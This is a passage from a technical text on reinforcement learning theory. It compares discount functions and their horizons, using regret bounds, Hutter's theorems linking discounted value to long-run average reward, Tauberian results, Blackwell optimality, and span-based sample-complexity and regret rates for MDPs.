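The next step is a lemma whose proof Leike and colleagues adapt from Hutter's work on average reward. It combines the leads D_t so that each difference d_k from step t₀ to step m counts exactly once. The difference d_k contributes to every lead D_t with t ≤ k, where it has weight γ_k/Γ_t. The lemma multiplies each D_t by a number b_t, where

b_(t₀) = Γ_(t₀)/γ_(t₀), and b_t = Γ_t · (1/γ_t − 1/γ_(t−1)) for t > t₀.

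The sum of b_t/Γ_t from t = t₀ to k is 1/γ_k, because the other terms cancel. The total weight of d_k is then γ_k · 1/γ_k = 1.

Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.99, the first multiplier is 100 and the others are 1. The first must be larger because rewards just after t₀ appear in only a few of the leads. Under the quadratic discount, the first is t₀ + 1 and the others are 2.

No b_t is negative, because the discount weights never increase. An upper limit of ε on each lead therefore gives an upper limit on their weighted sum. The numbers b_t add up to

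m − t₀ + 1 + Γ_(m+1)/γ_m.

The leads also include differences after step m, which regret does not count. Shortly before step m, π_m may ignore rewards that come only after step m, while the agent still works towards them. The agent may then receive much more reward than π_m after step m, so these differences can be as low as −1. Removing them adds at most Γ_(m+1)/γ_m to the bound.

The effective horizon limits this ratio. The next H_m(ε) steps hold at least a share 1 − ε of the remaining weight, and none of them has a weight above γ_m. Γ_m/γ_m is therefore at most H_m(ε)/(1 − ε). Adding everything up, and allowing for a loss of 1 at each step up to t₀, gives the lemma's bound:

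R_m ≤ t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + ((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)) · H_m(ε).

When we divide by m, the first term tends to zero and the second is at most about ε. The third also tends to zero if the horizon grows more slowly than m. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the regret is then sublinear.

The last term has the following size per step at m = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01.

| Discount function | H_m(0.01) | Last term divided by m |
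|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 459 | 0.0005 |
| Square-root | about 9,232 | 0.009 |
| Quadratic | about 99 million | 101 |

An agent can never lose more than 1 per step, so the bound is useless for the quadratic discount. Changing ε doesn't help, because the last term per step is about (1 + ε)/ε, which is always more than 2. Geometric discounting meets the horizon condition easily but makes recoverability much harder to satisfy.

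Even where the bound works, it can be far above the true regret. For the square-root agent in the journey example, the discounted lead stays below 0.01 from step 2,610 on. With t₀ = 2,610, the bound at m = 1,000,000 is about 22,000, while the true regret is 1,270.5.

### Weights that are zero or oscillate

If an agent gives no weight to odd steps and can choose between rewards of 0 and 1 on them, always choosing 0 on those steps is an optimal policy for the agent. Its regret then averages half a unit per step.

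Positive weights cause a similar problem if they keep rising and falling. Suppose the even steps have their square-root weights and each odd step has a tenth of the weight of the step after it. At every odd step, the agent can take a reward of 1 immediately or 1/4 at the next step. The later reward is worth 10 × 1/4 = 2.5 times as much to the agent, so the agent always waits. It earns 1/8 per step on average instead of 1/2.

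This environment is recoverable because each choice affects only the next reward and a single step's share of the remaining weight tends to zero. The horizon also grows more slowly than the agent's age, so only the oscillating weights cause the linear regret.

### How fast the horizon may grow

Leike and colleagues write that the theorem can also fail if the horizon grows linearly, because the agent might infinitely often explore for a constant fraction of its horizon. But an agent that is certain to do this, and loses a fixed amount of reward per step while exploring, is not optimal in mean. Under the quadratic discount, about half of the remaining weight at step t falls between steps t and 2t. If the agent explores throughout that period, the gap between its value and the optimal value at step t does not tend to zero. If the probability of exploring tends to zero instead, the expected loss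 per step does too.

A small change to the proof extends the theorem to linear horizons. Regret depends only on what π_m does in its first m steps, so we can let it follow π* from step m + 1 on. Recoverability then ensures that the agent's discounted lead over π_m at step m + 1 is at most ε once m is large. The original proof allows this lead to be as large as 1. With the smaller limit, the bound becomes

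R_m ≤ t₀ + ε · (m − t₀ + 1 + 2Γ_(m+1)/γ_m).

Under the quadratic discount, Γ_(m+1)/γ_m is exactly m, so the regret is at most t₀ + 3εm and therefore sublinear. For other power discounts, the ratio is about m/(β − 1), so the regret is also sublinear.

This result concerns expected reward. In a single life, a Thompson sampling agent with the quadratic discount may still lose a lot of reward during its long explorations.

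If the horizon grows faster than linearly, the theorem can fail even for a strongly optimal agent. Suppose the two arms of a bandit give rewards of 0 and 1. The agent pulls the worse arm from step k to step 2k − 1 for k = 100, 10^4, 10^8 and so on, squaring k each time, and otherwise pulls the better arm.

Under the near-harmonic discount, the steps from k to 2k − 1 hold only about ln 2/ln 2k of the remaining weight. With the later mistakes included, the gap is about 5 per cent at step 10^8 and 2.5 per cent at step 10^16, and it tends to zero. But by the end of every such stretch, the agent has pulled the worse arm in more than half of its steps so far. Its average reward climbs back towards 1 before the next stretch, then falls below 1/2 again.

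The near-harmonic agent in the journey example had the lowest regret because it followed its optimal policy exactly. A very long horizon makes an informed agent leave home early, but a learning agent with such a horizon can make very long mistakes and still be asymptotically optimal.

### Low regret without asymptotic optimality

The converse of the theorem is false. In an example by Leike and colleagues, the arms of a bandit again give rewards of 0 and 1, and an agent with geometric discounting pulls the worse arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It makes 20 such mistakes in its first million steps, so its regret over those steps is 20, and its regret grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. But like the similar agent in the earlier bandit table, it is only weakly optimal, not strongly optimal or optimal in mean.

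With the square-root discount, a single mistake eventually has almost no effect on the gap, but longer runs of mistakes can keep the gap from shrinking. Suppose the agent pulls the worse arm for √t steps starting at each of the steps t = 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on. It makes 1,023 mistakes in its first million steps, or about 0.1 per cent. Yet the gap at the start of each late stretch is about 39 per cent, however old the agent is. Under the quadratic discount, a run of mistakes would have to last for a fixed fraction of the agent's age to have this effect, and the regret would then no longer be sublinear.

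Weak optimality limits the average gap, which is closer to what regret measures, and it can replace optimality in mean in the theorem. The proof uses the sum of the leads D_t, each multiplied by b_t. If b_t stays bounded and the average gap vanishes, this sum grows more slowly than m. b_t is bounded under the geometric, square-root and quadratic discounts, so BayesExp with the square-root discount, for example, has sublinear regret in recoverable environments.

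### No guaranteed rate

The theorem gives no rate at which the average loss falls. The bound contains the step t₀, which depends on how quickly the agent learns and how much reward a late error loses in its environment. Neither has a general limit. In the bandit with rewards of 0 and 1, an agent could pull the worse arm for its first billion steps, receiving no reward, and the better arm from then on. It would still be strongly optimal and have sublinear regret.

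Leike and colleagues say they have no rate because their assumptions about the class of environments are weak, and they think finite guarantees are probably impossible without stronger assumptions. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) gives an explicit bound on the total reward lost by an agent that summarises its history in a limited number of states. Over T steps, the main part of the bound grows roughly like T^(4/5), and another part grows in proportion to T if the summary loses relevant information.

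A regret bound with an explicit rate may still be uninformative over any realistic lifetime. With 10 agent states, 2 actions and a reward averaging time (how long a policy's average reward takes to settle) of 10 steps, the T^(4/5) part of the bound alone exceeds T until after step 10^18. Until then, the bound is no help in limiting regret, because an agent whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 can never lose more than T in total over T steps.

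## When does high discounted value mean a high long-run average?

Regret compares an agent with the best policy for its environment. A more basic question is whether the discounted value the agent maximises agrees with the average reward the designer may care about, given the same stream of rewards. According to Hutter, this depends on whether the agent's horizon grows faster or slower than its age.

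### Hutter's three theorems

Let r_1, r_2, … be any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1, produced by any policy and environment. Let A_m = (r_1 + … + r_m)/m be the average over the first m steps, and let V_t be the discounted value of the rewards from step t on. Hutter asks whether A_m converges as m grows, whether V_t converges as t grows, and whether the limits are equal. The discount weights only need to be positive, have a finite sum and never increase.

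The conditions involve tγ_t/Γ_t, which is the agent's age divided by its quasi-horizon.

- If A_m and V_t both have limits, the limits are equal.
- If tγ_t/Γ_t stays below some fixed number, so that the horizon grows at least in proportion to age, then a limit α for A_m implies the same limit for V_t.
- If Γ_t/(tγ_t) stays below some fixed number, so that the horizon grows at most in proportion to age, then a limit α for V_t implies the same limit for A_m.

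| Discount function | tγ_t/Γ_t | Does a limiting average imply a limiting value? | Does a limiting value imply a limiting average? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | (1 − γ)t, tends to infinity | no | yes |
| Square-root | ≈ √t/2, tends to infinity | no | yes |
| Quadratic | t/(t + 1), tends to 1 | yes | yes |
| Power, β > 1 | tends to β − 1 | yes | yes |
| Near-harmonic | ≈ 1/ln t, tends to 0 | yes | no |

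Hutter also proves that these conditions are necessary. For every non-increasing discount function that violates one of them, he constructs rewards for which one limit exists and the other doesn't.

### Alternating rewards and longer runs

Suppose the rewards are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Their average tends to 1/2. Under geometric discounting, V_t is 1/(1 + γ) when the next reward is 1 and γ/(1 + γ) when it is 0. With γ = 0.99, V_t alternates forever between 0.5025 and 0.4975.

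Hutter's next example has one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on. The average again tends to 1/2, because each run becomes short compared with the time before it. Around step 1,000,000 a run lasts about 1,414 steps, and the geometric agent with γ = 0.99 has 99 per cent of its remaining weight within about a third of that length. Its value is therefore almost 1 at the start of a run of 1s and almost 0 at the start of a run of 0s. The quadratic agent has half of its remaining weight in the next million steps, which contain almost 600 runs, so its value tends to 1/2.

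The square-root agent's value V_t also keeps swinging, between about 0.33 and 0.67. Its horizon and the runs both grow like √t, so each run takes up about 51 per cent of the weight that remains when it starts.

If the runs double in length, with one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, the average has no limit. It is about 2/3 after each run of 1s and 1/3 after each run of 0s. The quadratic value varies over the same range in the opposite direction, since it is highest at the start of a run of 1s, when the average is lowest. Under the near-harmonic discount, half of the weight remaining at step 2^20 lies beyond step 2^40, and the 1s and 0s in the 20 runs in between have roughly equal total weight. The near-harmonic value therefore tends to 1/2.

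| Long-run range | Average | Geometric, γ = 0.99 | Square-root | Quadratic | Near-harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating rewards | 1/2 | 0.4975 to 0.5025 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of 1, 2, 3, 4, … steps | 1/2 | 0 to 1 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of 1, 2, 4, 8, … steps | 1/3 to 2/3 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1/3 to 2/3 | 1/2 |

### How the proofs work

To get from discounted values to averages, Hutter combines the values V_t so that every reward up to step m counts equally. The multipliers are the ones that Leike and colleagues later used for regret. Under the quadratic discount they all equal 2, which gives an exact formula:

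A_m = 2 · (V_1 + … + V_m)/m − V_(m+1).

The last term removes the rewards after step m. If V_t tends to α, the right-hand side tends to 2α − α = α.

For other discounts, let c_m = Γ_(m+1)/(mγ_m). The factors 2 and 1 become 1 + c_m and c_m, and the average of the values becomes a weighted average. If all late values are within ε of α, the average reward is eventually within about (1 + 2c_m)ε of α. At m = 1,000,000, c_m is about 0.0001 for the geometric discount with γ = 0.99, 1 for the quadratic and 14 for the near-harmonic. The argument fails for the near-harmonic discount because c_m grows without limit.

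In the other direction, from averages to value, Hutter cuts the discount weights into horizontal slices. For each j from t on, one slice has height γ_j − γ_(j+1) and gives equal weight to the steps from t to j. The rewards in this slice add up to jA_j − (t − 1)A_(t−1), so V_t is a combination of averages. If these averages are all within ε of α, then V_t is within (1 + 2tγ_t/Γ_t)ε of α. This bound is at most 3ε for the quadratic discount. For the square-root discount at step 1,000,000, it is about 1,000ε, which is useless unless the average is extremely steady. A run of a few thousand rewards hardly changes an average over a million steps, but it can fill most of the square-root agent's horizon.

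These two arguments also prove that the limits of V_t and A_m are equal if both exist. If Γ_t/(tγ_t) is bounded, the first argument applies. Otherwise, the horizon is long compared with the agent's age at infinitely many ages. At those ages the slicing argument puts V_t close to the limit of A_m, so V_t must have the same limit. Hutter needs to combine the arguments because a discount function can alternate between geometric and near-harmonic stretches and so violate the conditions of both one-way theorems.

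The slices and the multipliers are only non-negative if the weights never increase. Hutter shows that smoothness alone is not enough, using the weights

γ_t = (2 + cos(π√(2t)))/t².

The ratio of successive weights tends to 1, but the weights keep rising and falling. If the rewards alternate between runs of 1s and 0s, with run lengths 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the low weights always fall on the runs of 1s. The average tends to 1/2, while the discounted value tends to 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.34. Hutter gives 1/2 − 1/π, or about 0.18, but the mean of the cosine over a run of 1s is −2/π, so the value is (2 − 2/π)/4. With either figure, the discounted value and the average have different limits.

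### Values that stay high without settling

An agent's value may stay high without converging. Suppose V_t is at least 0.9 from some age on. Since V_(m+1) is at most 1, the average is eventually at least about 0.9(1 + c_m) − c_m = 0.9 − 0.1c_m. For the geometric and square-root discounts, c_m tends to zero, so the average eventually stays above every level below 0.9.

Under the quadratic discount the average can fall to 0.81. This happens if the agent earns 0.9 per step up to step 0.9m, nothing from there to step m, and 1 per step for a long time afterwards. At step 0.9m, nine tenths of the remaining weight lies beyond step m, so the value is still 0.9, but the average at step m is 0.9 × 0.9. The exact formula for A_m shows that this is the worst case, because the average is lowest if V_(m+1) is 1 and the earlier values are as low as possible. The value rises fastest while the agent earns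 nothing, and even then only in proportion to the agent's age, which limits how low the earlier values can be.

Under the near-harmonic discount, a value that stays high does not guarantee that the average stays above any positive level. For example, an agent might earn 1 per step up to step 10^9, nothing until step 10^10, and 1 per step for a very long time after that. Its value never falls below about 0.9, but its average at step 10^10 is 0.1. A similar gap from step 10^90 to step 10^100 would bring the average down to about 10^(−10).

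### Optimal values under different weights

Mathematicians have studied a related question for agents that choose their actions. They fix a starting state and compare the optimal value under different weights as those weights shift toward later rewards. Results that infer the limit of one kind of average from the limit of another are called Tauberian theorems.

If there are no choices to make, a theorem by Hardy and Littlewood shows that plain averages and geometric discounting agree in the limit. For any bounded sequence of rewards, the average over the first n steps converges as n grows exactly when the geometric value from step 1 converges as γ tends to 1, and the two limits are equal. For the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., the value from step 1 is 1/(1 + γ), which tends to 1/2. Hutter keeps γ fixed and moves the starting step, so his value for the same rewards has no limit.

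If the agent can choose, its best policy may depend on the weights, and different ways of making it more patient can lead to different limiting values. *General limit value in Dynamic Programming* (Renault, 2013) builds on a simple tree in which the agent picks a number n, then receives n rewards of 0, n rewards of 1, and 0 forever after. To maximize its average over N steps, the agent picks n = N/2 and gets 1/2. Under geometric discounting it gets γ^n − γ^(2n), which is at most 1/4 however close γ is to 1. With the quadratic discount, an agent that makes this choice at a late age gets at most about 0.17.

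Lehrer and Sorin proved in *A uniform tauberian theorem in dynamic programming* (1992) that this cannot happen if convergence is uniform, meaning that a single horizon is long enough for every starting state. The optimal n-step averages converge uniformly exactly when the optimal geometric values do, and the limits are equal. Convergence is not uniform in the tree, because for every n, some state has exactly n rewards of 1 left, so its optimal n-step average is 1 although its long-run average is 0. In *Asymptotic Properties in Dynamic Programming*, Monderer and Sorin extended the theorem to certain other ordered families of weights.

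Renault allows any weights that add up to 1 and measures their impatience by the sum of the absolute changes from one weight to the next. If the weights never increase, this sum equals the first weight. For an agent of age t, the first weight is γ_t/Γ_t, the inverse of its quasi-horizon, so its impatience tends to zero as the quasi-horizon grows without bound.

If the optimal values converge uniformly as impatience tends to zero, their limit is the same function v* for every sequence of weights. For each choice of weights, consider the most the agent can get from a state if it may first take any number of steps that don't count. The lowest of these amounts is v* at that state, so time spent on a repair of any fixed length doesn't reduce v*. With finitely many states, the optimal values always converge to v*. An agent with a growing horizon becomes more patient while its state also changes.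 Because the convergence is uniform, its optimal value at a late age is close to v* at whatever state it is in by then.

A high discounted value does not guarantee a high long-run average if the weights oscillate, even when each weight is small. Renault shows this with a two-state example much like the machine that gives reward only on even steps or only on odd steps.

### A gamble that the agent has to repeat

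Renault asked whether uniform convergence of the plain averages guarantees convergence for all weights of vanishing impatience, and proved that it does when there are no decisions to make. Ziliotto (2016, *Tauberian theorems for general iterations of operators*) showed that the guarantee fails in general, even if the weights never increase.

In his counterexample, the agent waits m steps without reward and then gambles. If it loses, it falls into a trap with zero reward forever. If it wins, it earns 1 per step for m² steps and starts again. The probability of losing falls towards zero extremely slowly as m grows. To maximise its average over n steps, the agent waits about √n steps, gambles once and earns 1 per step for almost all the remaining time, so its optimal average tends to 1 as n grows.

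Now suppose time is divided into N periods, each vastly longer than all earlier periods combined, and each period has a total weight of 1/N. A win in one period secures reward for only a tiny part of the next, so the agent must gamble again in each period to earn a substantial reward there. Ziliotto shows that it almost certainly falls into the trap after about √N gambles, so it earns a reward in only a small fraction of the N periods. The optimal value therefore tends to zero as N grows, even though the largest single weight also tends to zero.

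This requires infinitely many states, because with finitely many states and actions, the optimal value converges to the same limit for all non-increasing weights as the first weight tends to zero. Ziliotto proves this for zero-sum stochastic games, in which two players with opposite interests act in a changing environment. An MDP is the special case with one player.

He also gives a simple strategy that comes arbitrarily close to the optimum in these finite games once the first weight is small enough. At each step t, the player acts as if it had the fixed geometric discount factor 1 − γ_t/Γ_t. For the quadratic discount this is t/(t + 1), which is 0.99 at step 99 and 0.999 at step 999. An agent that raises its discount factor in this way can depart from its earlier plans, but in a finite environment its loss under its date-based weights tends to zero as its starting age increases.

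*A Tauberian theorem for nonexpansive operators and applications to zero-sum stochastic games* (Ziliotto, 2015) extends Lehrer and Sorin's equivalence to games with infinitely many states, under mild assumptions. *Tauberian theorem for value functions* (2016) derives such a result using only the dynamic programming principle, which computes a value from the values at later times. The convergence must still be uniform across starting states. Ziliotto constructs a game with finitely many hidden states in which, from one known starting state, the discounted value tends to 1/2 and the n-step average tends to a higher number. The players' best choices stay the same throughout the discounted game but can depend on how many steps remain in the n-step game.

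### Should the horizon keep pace with age?

Hutter recommends the quadratic discount. Its horizon is proportional to the agent's age, so the designer doesn't have to fix a number of steps in advance. Power discounts are also the boundary case in which the average reward has a limit if and only if the discounted value does.

The second property can affect decisions. Suppose the rewards alternate between runs of 0s and runs of 1s, with run lengths 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. At the start of a late run of 0s, the agent gets a single chance to switch permanently to a steady reward of 0.4. The square-root agent values not switching at 0.33, so it switches and lowers its long-run average from 0.5 to 0.4. The quadratic agent values not switching at almost 0.5, so it stays.

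Hutter's theorems hold for every power discount, but the error bounds in his proofs are one reason to choose β = 2. If the averages are within ε of their limit, the value is eventually within (2β − 1)ε of it, and if the values are within ε of their limit, the average is eventually within about ε(β + 1)/(β − 1). Both factors are 3 for β = 2, whereas they are 5 and 2 for β = 3, and 2 and 5 for β = 1.5.

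Leike and colleagues' regret theorem, by contrast, requires a horizon that grows more slowly than age, which rules out all power discounts. The two results are compatible because they guarantee different things. Hutter takes the rewards as given and does not consider whether another policy would have earned more. If an agent is stuck in a trap and earns nothing, its value and its average both tend to zero, as his theorem requires. Leike and colleagues compare a learning agent with the best policy, so they have to assume that the environment is recoverable. Their theorem does not require any limit to exist. If an environment alternates between rewarding and not rewarding the agent in runs of doubling length, whatever the agent does, the average never converges but the regret is zero.

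The difference in growth rates comes from the rewards after step m, which both proofs have to remove. Hutter assumes that the value converges, so he knows V_(m+1) to within ε and can allow a linear horizon. The regret proof has no such assumption, but a small change extends it to linear horizons too, so the regret theorem is a weak argument against the quadratic discount.

Learning is a stronger reason for the horizon to grow slowly. In suitable classes of ergodic MDPs, any unbounded growth of the horizon is enough for learning. But in the class of all computable environments, exploring may take a whole horizon, and no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal under the quadratic discount. A designer who expects mistakes and experiments of limited length can therefore follow Hutter, but one who wants guarantees for a much wider class has reason to choose slower growth.

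Many researchers keep geometric weights instead. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, leave out quadratic and other power discounts because they lack a useful decomposition that geometric discounting has. In a finite MDP, this decomposition expresses a fixed policy's unnormalized discounted sum as its long-run average divided by 1 − γ, plus a correction for the starting state, plus a remainder that vanishes as γ tends to 1.

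## Can a fixed discount factor close to 1 replace a growing horizon?

In any single finite MDP, an agent with a high enough fixed discount factor eventually earns as much reward per step as one with a growing horizon. How high the factor must be depends on how long recovery takes in that environment, so the designer needs to know an upper bound on the recovery time in advance.

### Choosing γ for a known recovery time

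Under geometric discounting, a recovery that takes D steps on average reduces the agent's value by at most a fraction D(1 − γ). Setting γ = 1 − ε/D limits this loss to ε and gives a quasi-horizon 1/(1 − γ) of D/ε steps. For D = 100 and a loss of at most 1 per cent, γ is 0.9999 and the quasi-horizon is 10,000 steps. The agent has to look 46,050 steps ahead to capture 99 per cent of the remaining discount weight.

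If the agent earns nothing during a repair of exactly D steps, it loses 1 − γ^D.

| Recovery time D | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% |

A tenfold increase in the recovery time calls for a horizon ten times as long.

For every fixed γ, some environment has recoveries that are too long for the agent to attempt. If the journey without reward from home to the better place takes D steps instead of 69, the agent leaves only if γ^D is at least 1/2. With γ = 0.9999, it leaves immediately if the journey takes 6,931 steps, but never if it takes 6,932. The quadratic agent sets out on the 6,932-step journey at step 16,735, and choosing its discount function did not require knowing the journey's length.

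### Blackwell optimality

A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal from every state for all discount factors above some threshold below 1. Every MDP with finitely many states and actions has such a policy, and Zurek and Chen (2024) build their analysis on one in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*.

This holds because only finitely many policies choose each action from the current state alone, and for every γ at least one of them is optimal. The value of each is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such functions are either identical or equal at only finitely many points, so the ranking of the policies changes only finitely often as γ rises to 1. After the last change, the best policy stays best. It also has the highest long-run average reward, because each policy's normalised value tends to its average reward as γ tends to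 1.

The threshold depends on the transition probabilities and rewards, which a learning agent does not know. In the journey example, the threshold for a journey of D steps is 2^(−1/D), which is 0.990005 for 69 steps, 0.99931 for 1,000 and 0.9999993 for a million, so it can be arbitrarily close to 1.

Raising γ until the agent's policy stops changing is an unreliable way to find the threshold. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives an example in which an agent chooses between an immediate reward of 10 on the left and successive rewards of 0, 50 and −50 on the right. The right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only if γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. A designer who raised γ from 0.3 to 0.7 would see the agent go right every time, although left is better at every γ from 0.8 up.

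Near-ties can also push the threshold towards 1, but they do little harm. Suppose an agent that earns 0.5 per step can give up one step's reward to earn 0.5001 per step from then on. It does so only if γ is at least 0.9998, but with a lower γ it loses only 0.0001 per step. A designer who accepts a small loss in average reward can therefore often use a much shorter horizon than Blackwell optimality requires.

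### From discounted to average reward

The loss in average reward depends on the bias function v, which appeared earlier in the average-reward equation for partially observable environments. For each starting state, v gives the total reward an agent can expect relative to the best long-run average. The span C is the difference between the highest and lowest values of v. In the 69-step journey, the span is 69, because an agent at home forgoes 69 units of reward before it starts earning the average of 1 per step.

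The diameter is the expected travel time between the two states that are furthest apart when the agent takes the fastest route, so it is the longest recovery time in the MDP. Since no reward exceeds 1, the span is never larger than the diameter, but it can be much smaller. If each step of the journey gave a reward of 0.99 instead of 0, the diameter would still be 69, but the span would be 0.69.

In a weakly communicating MDP, an optimal policy for the discount factor γ has a long-run average reward at most (1 − γ)C below the best average ρ. The average-reward equation shows that the policy's normalised value is at least ρ − (1 − γ)C in every state. The same bound therefore holds when this value is averaged over states, weighted by how often the agent visits each one in the long run. Under this weighting, the expected reward k steps ahead equals the policy's long-run average reward for every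 k, so the averaged value equals it too.

To lose at most ε per step, the designer can set γ = 1 − ε/C. More data cannot replace this adjustment. *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024) notes that an error of order (1 − γ)C can remain even with infinitely many samples.

Zurek and Chen use this choice of γ, up to a constant factor, to learn from a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. In a weakly communicating MDP with S states and A actions, they need about SAC/ε² samples, the best possible rate, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Two earlier methods based on the span needed more samples. Wang and colleagues (2022) needed about SAC/ε³, and Zhang and Xie (2023) needed about SAC²/ε². With 10 states, 2 actions, a span of C = 100 and ε = 0.01, the formulas give 20 million samples for Zurek and Chen's method and 2 billion for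 each of the earlier methods.

The improvement comes from a tighter bound on the variance of the total discounted reward. Standard analyses bound this variance by the square of the quasi-horizon, which is 100 million for a quasi-horizon of 10,000 steps. Zurek and Chen show that under the best policy it is at most about C times the quasi-horizon, or 1 million for C = 100. They divide time into blocks of C steps. Within each block, chance can change the reward by at most C, and the state the agent ends up in can change its expected future reward by only about another C, however long the horizon is.

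Under this analysis, the number of samples needed to estimate the unnormalised discounted total to a fixed accuracy still grows with the horizon, but as its square rather than its cube, which is the rate in the general worst case.

### MDPs that are not weakly communicating

The span alone is not enough to choose γ if different states can lead to different long-run averages. In an example by Zurek and Chen, an agent chooses between a reward of 0.5 forever and a reward of 1 for N steps on average, followed by 0 forever. The span is zero because the best policy earns 0.5 from the first step, but a discounted agent takes the temporary reward of 1 unless its quasi-horizon is longer than about N. With N = 20,000 and γ = 0.9999, the agent values the temporary reward at 0.67 and the permanent one at 0.5, so it chooses the temporary reward and gets a long-run average of 0 instead of 0.5.

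Zurek and Chen therefore add a second quantity, B, which is an upper bound, under any policy, on the expected time an agent spends in states that it eventually leaves for good. They prove that with γ = 1 − ε/(B + C), the best discounted policy earns an average reward within 3ε of the best possible average from every starting state. For B = 20,000 and ε = 0.01, the quasi-horizon is at least 2 million steps. Learning takes about SA(B + C)/ε² samples, which is again the best possible rate. These results assume a simulator, because an agent that learns from a single life might fall into a trap.

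### Choosing the horizon from data

The designer cannot generally estimate the span first and then choose γ. Zurek and Chen prove that for any number of samples n and any T, there are two MDPs, one with span 1 and the other with span T, that cannot be reliably told apart using n samples from each state. The diameter is easier to estimate and could replace the span in the formula for γ, but it may be far larger than the span.

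*Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (Zurek and Chen, 2025) gives a way to choose the horizon without estimating the span. Given n samples for each state and action, the algorithm tries every quasi-horizon that is a power of two between √n and n. For each one, it computes a nearly optimal policy for the estimated MDP and a lower bound on that policy's average reward. It then keeps the policy with the highest bound. For n = 1,000,000, it tries only ten horizons, from 1,024 to 524,288 steps.

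In weakly communicating MDPs, this method needs about as many samples as one that is given the span. This is consistent with the earlier impossibility result, because the method bounds the average reward directly. The two MDPs in that result have only one action, so the agent cannot choose a bad policy in either.

A simpler method always uses a horizon of √n. Its discounting error is about C/√n, so it needs about C²/ε² samples for each state and action. With C = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is 100 million, compared with about 1 million for the calibrated horizon. Both methods replace a fixed discount factor with a horizon that grows as the data accumulate.

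### Measuring regret from the states the agent visits

Learning from a single life requires a measure of regret, and research on discounted MDPs often uses one that is too lenient about recovery. The γ-regret, introduced in *Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2020), compares each reward with the optimal discounted value of the state in which the agent receives it. With normalised values, it is

(V*(s_1) − r_1) + (V*(s_2) − r_2) + … + (V*(s_T) − r_T),

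where s_t is the state the agent visits at step t.

Suppose the agent's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever, when another would have led to 1 forever. The first term of the γ-regret is 1, and all later terms are 0 because the optimal value and the reward are then both 0. The γ-regret therefore stays at 1, while the ordinary regret grows by 1 at every step. The geometric agent that stays at home instead of making the 69-step journey has a γ-regret of zero, because its reward of 1/2 equals the optimal value at home for γ = 0.99. Its ordinary regret after a million steps is 499,931.

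*Slowly Changing Adversarial Bandit Algorithms are Efficient for Discounted MDPs* (2022) uses a related definition, the sum of V*(s_t) − V_t(s_t), where V_t is the value of the agent's policy. The terms of this sum are the same gaps that must vanish for asymptotic optimality. *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (2023) points out that V_t can be defined for an agent that keeps its present policy or for one that goes on learning. Either way, the comparison starts from the state the agent has reached, so a mistake that lowers V* also lowers the standard for all later steps.

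Some researchers regard this as an advantage. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) averages the losses from the visited states so that irreversible early mistakes do not dominate the result. *Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes* (Adelman, Keceli and Olivares Nadal, 2024) defines "residual regret" as the loss from the present state onward and proves that its expected value falls to zero exponentially fast under Thompson sampling. The paper's assumptions make the whole state space accessible, so this proof does not cover traps.

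*Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming* (2023) instead evaluates every policy from the same initial states, so a bad position no longer lowers the standard for judging the agent. However, the method needs an action that returns the agent to a random initial state, which an agent with a single continuous life does not have.

### Regret rates in finite MDPs

In a weakly communicating MDP, an agent can limit its ordinary regret by limiting its γ-regret. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, use the inequality

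regret ≤ T · (max V* − min V*) + γ-regret,

where regret means the shortfall from T times the best long-run average. It holds because this average is never higher than the largest value of V*. For the agent that stays at home, V* ranges from 0.5 at home to 1 at the better place, so the first term is 500,000 after a million steps, which is exactly the agent's shortfall. The earlier figure of 499,931 is lower by 69 because it compares the agent with a policy that also has to make the journey. In general, as *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes, the best policy's expected total differs from T times the best average by at most the span.

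The difference between the largest and smallest values of V* is at most 2(1 − γ)C. Zamir and colleagues set γ = 1 − 1/T, where T is the length of the agent's life in steps, so the first term is at most 2C over that life. The quasi-horizon is then also T steps.

With such a long horizon, the usual bounds on γ-regret are useless. In the worst case, γ-regret grows like √(SAT/(1 − γ)), so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.9999 multiplies it by ten. At γ = 1 − 1/T, the formula gives √(SA) · T, which is more than the agent could lose. Zamir and colleagues' algorithm, FOCUS, avoids this because its bound depends on the span of the values instead of the horizon. FOCUS estimates the transition probabilities, adds a bonus to the value of actions it has rarely tried, and limits how much its value estimates can vary between states. It solves the estimated MDP again whenever its visits to some state-action pair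 double.

The best possible regret over a long life is about √(CSAT), again ignoring constants and logarithms. In 2008, Auer and colleagues proved that their algorithm UCRL2 has regret of at most about DS√(AT), where D is the diameter, and that no algorithm can do better than about √(DSAT) in the worst case. With 10 states, 2 actions, a diameter and span of 100, and T = 100 million, UCRL2's bound is about 14 million and the optimal rate is about 450,000.

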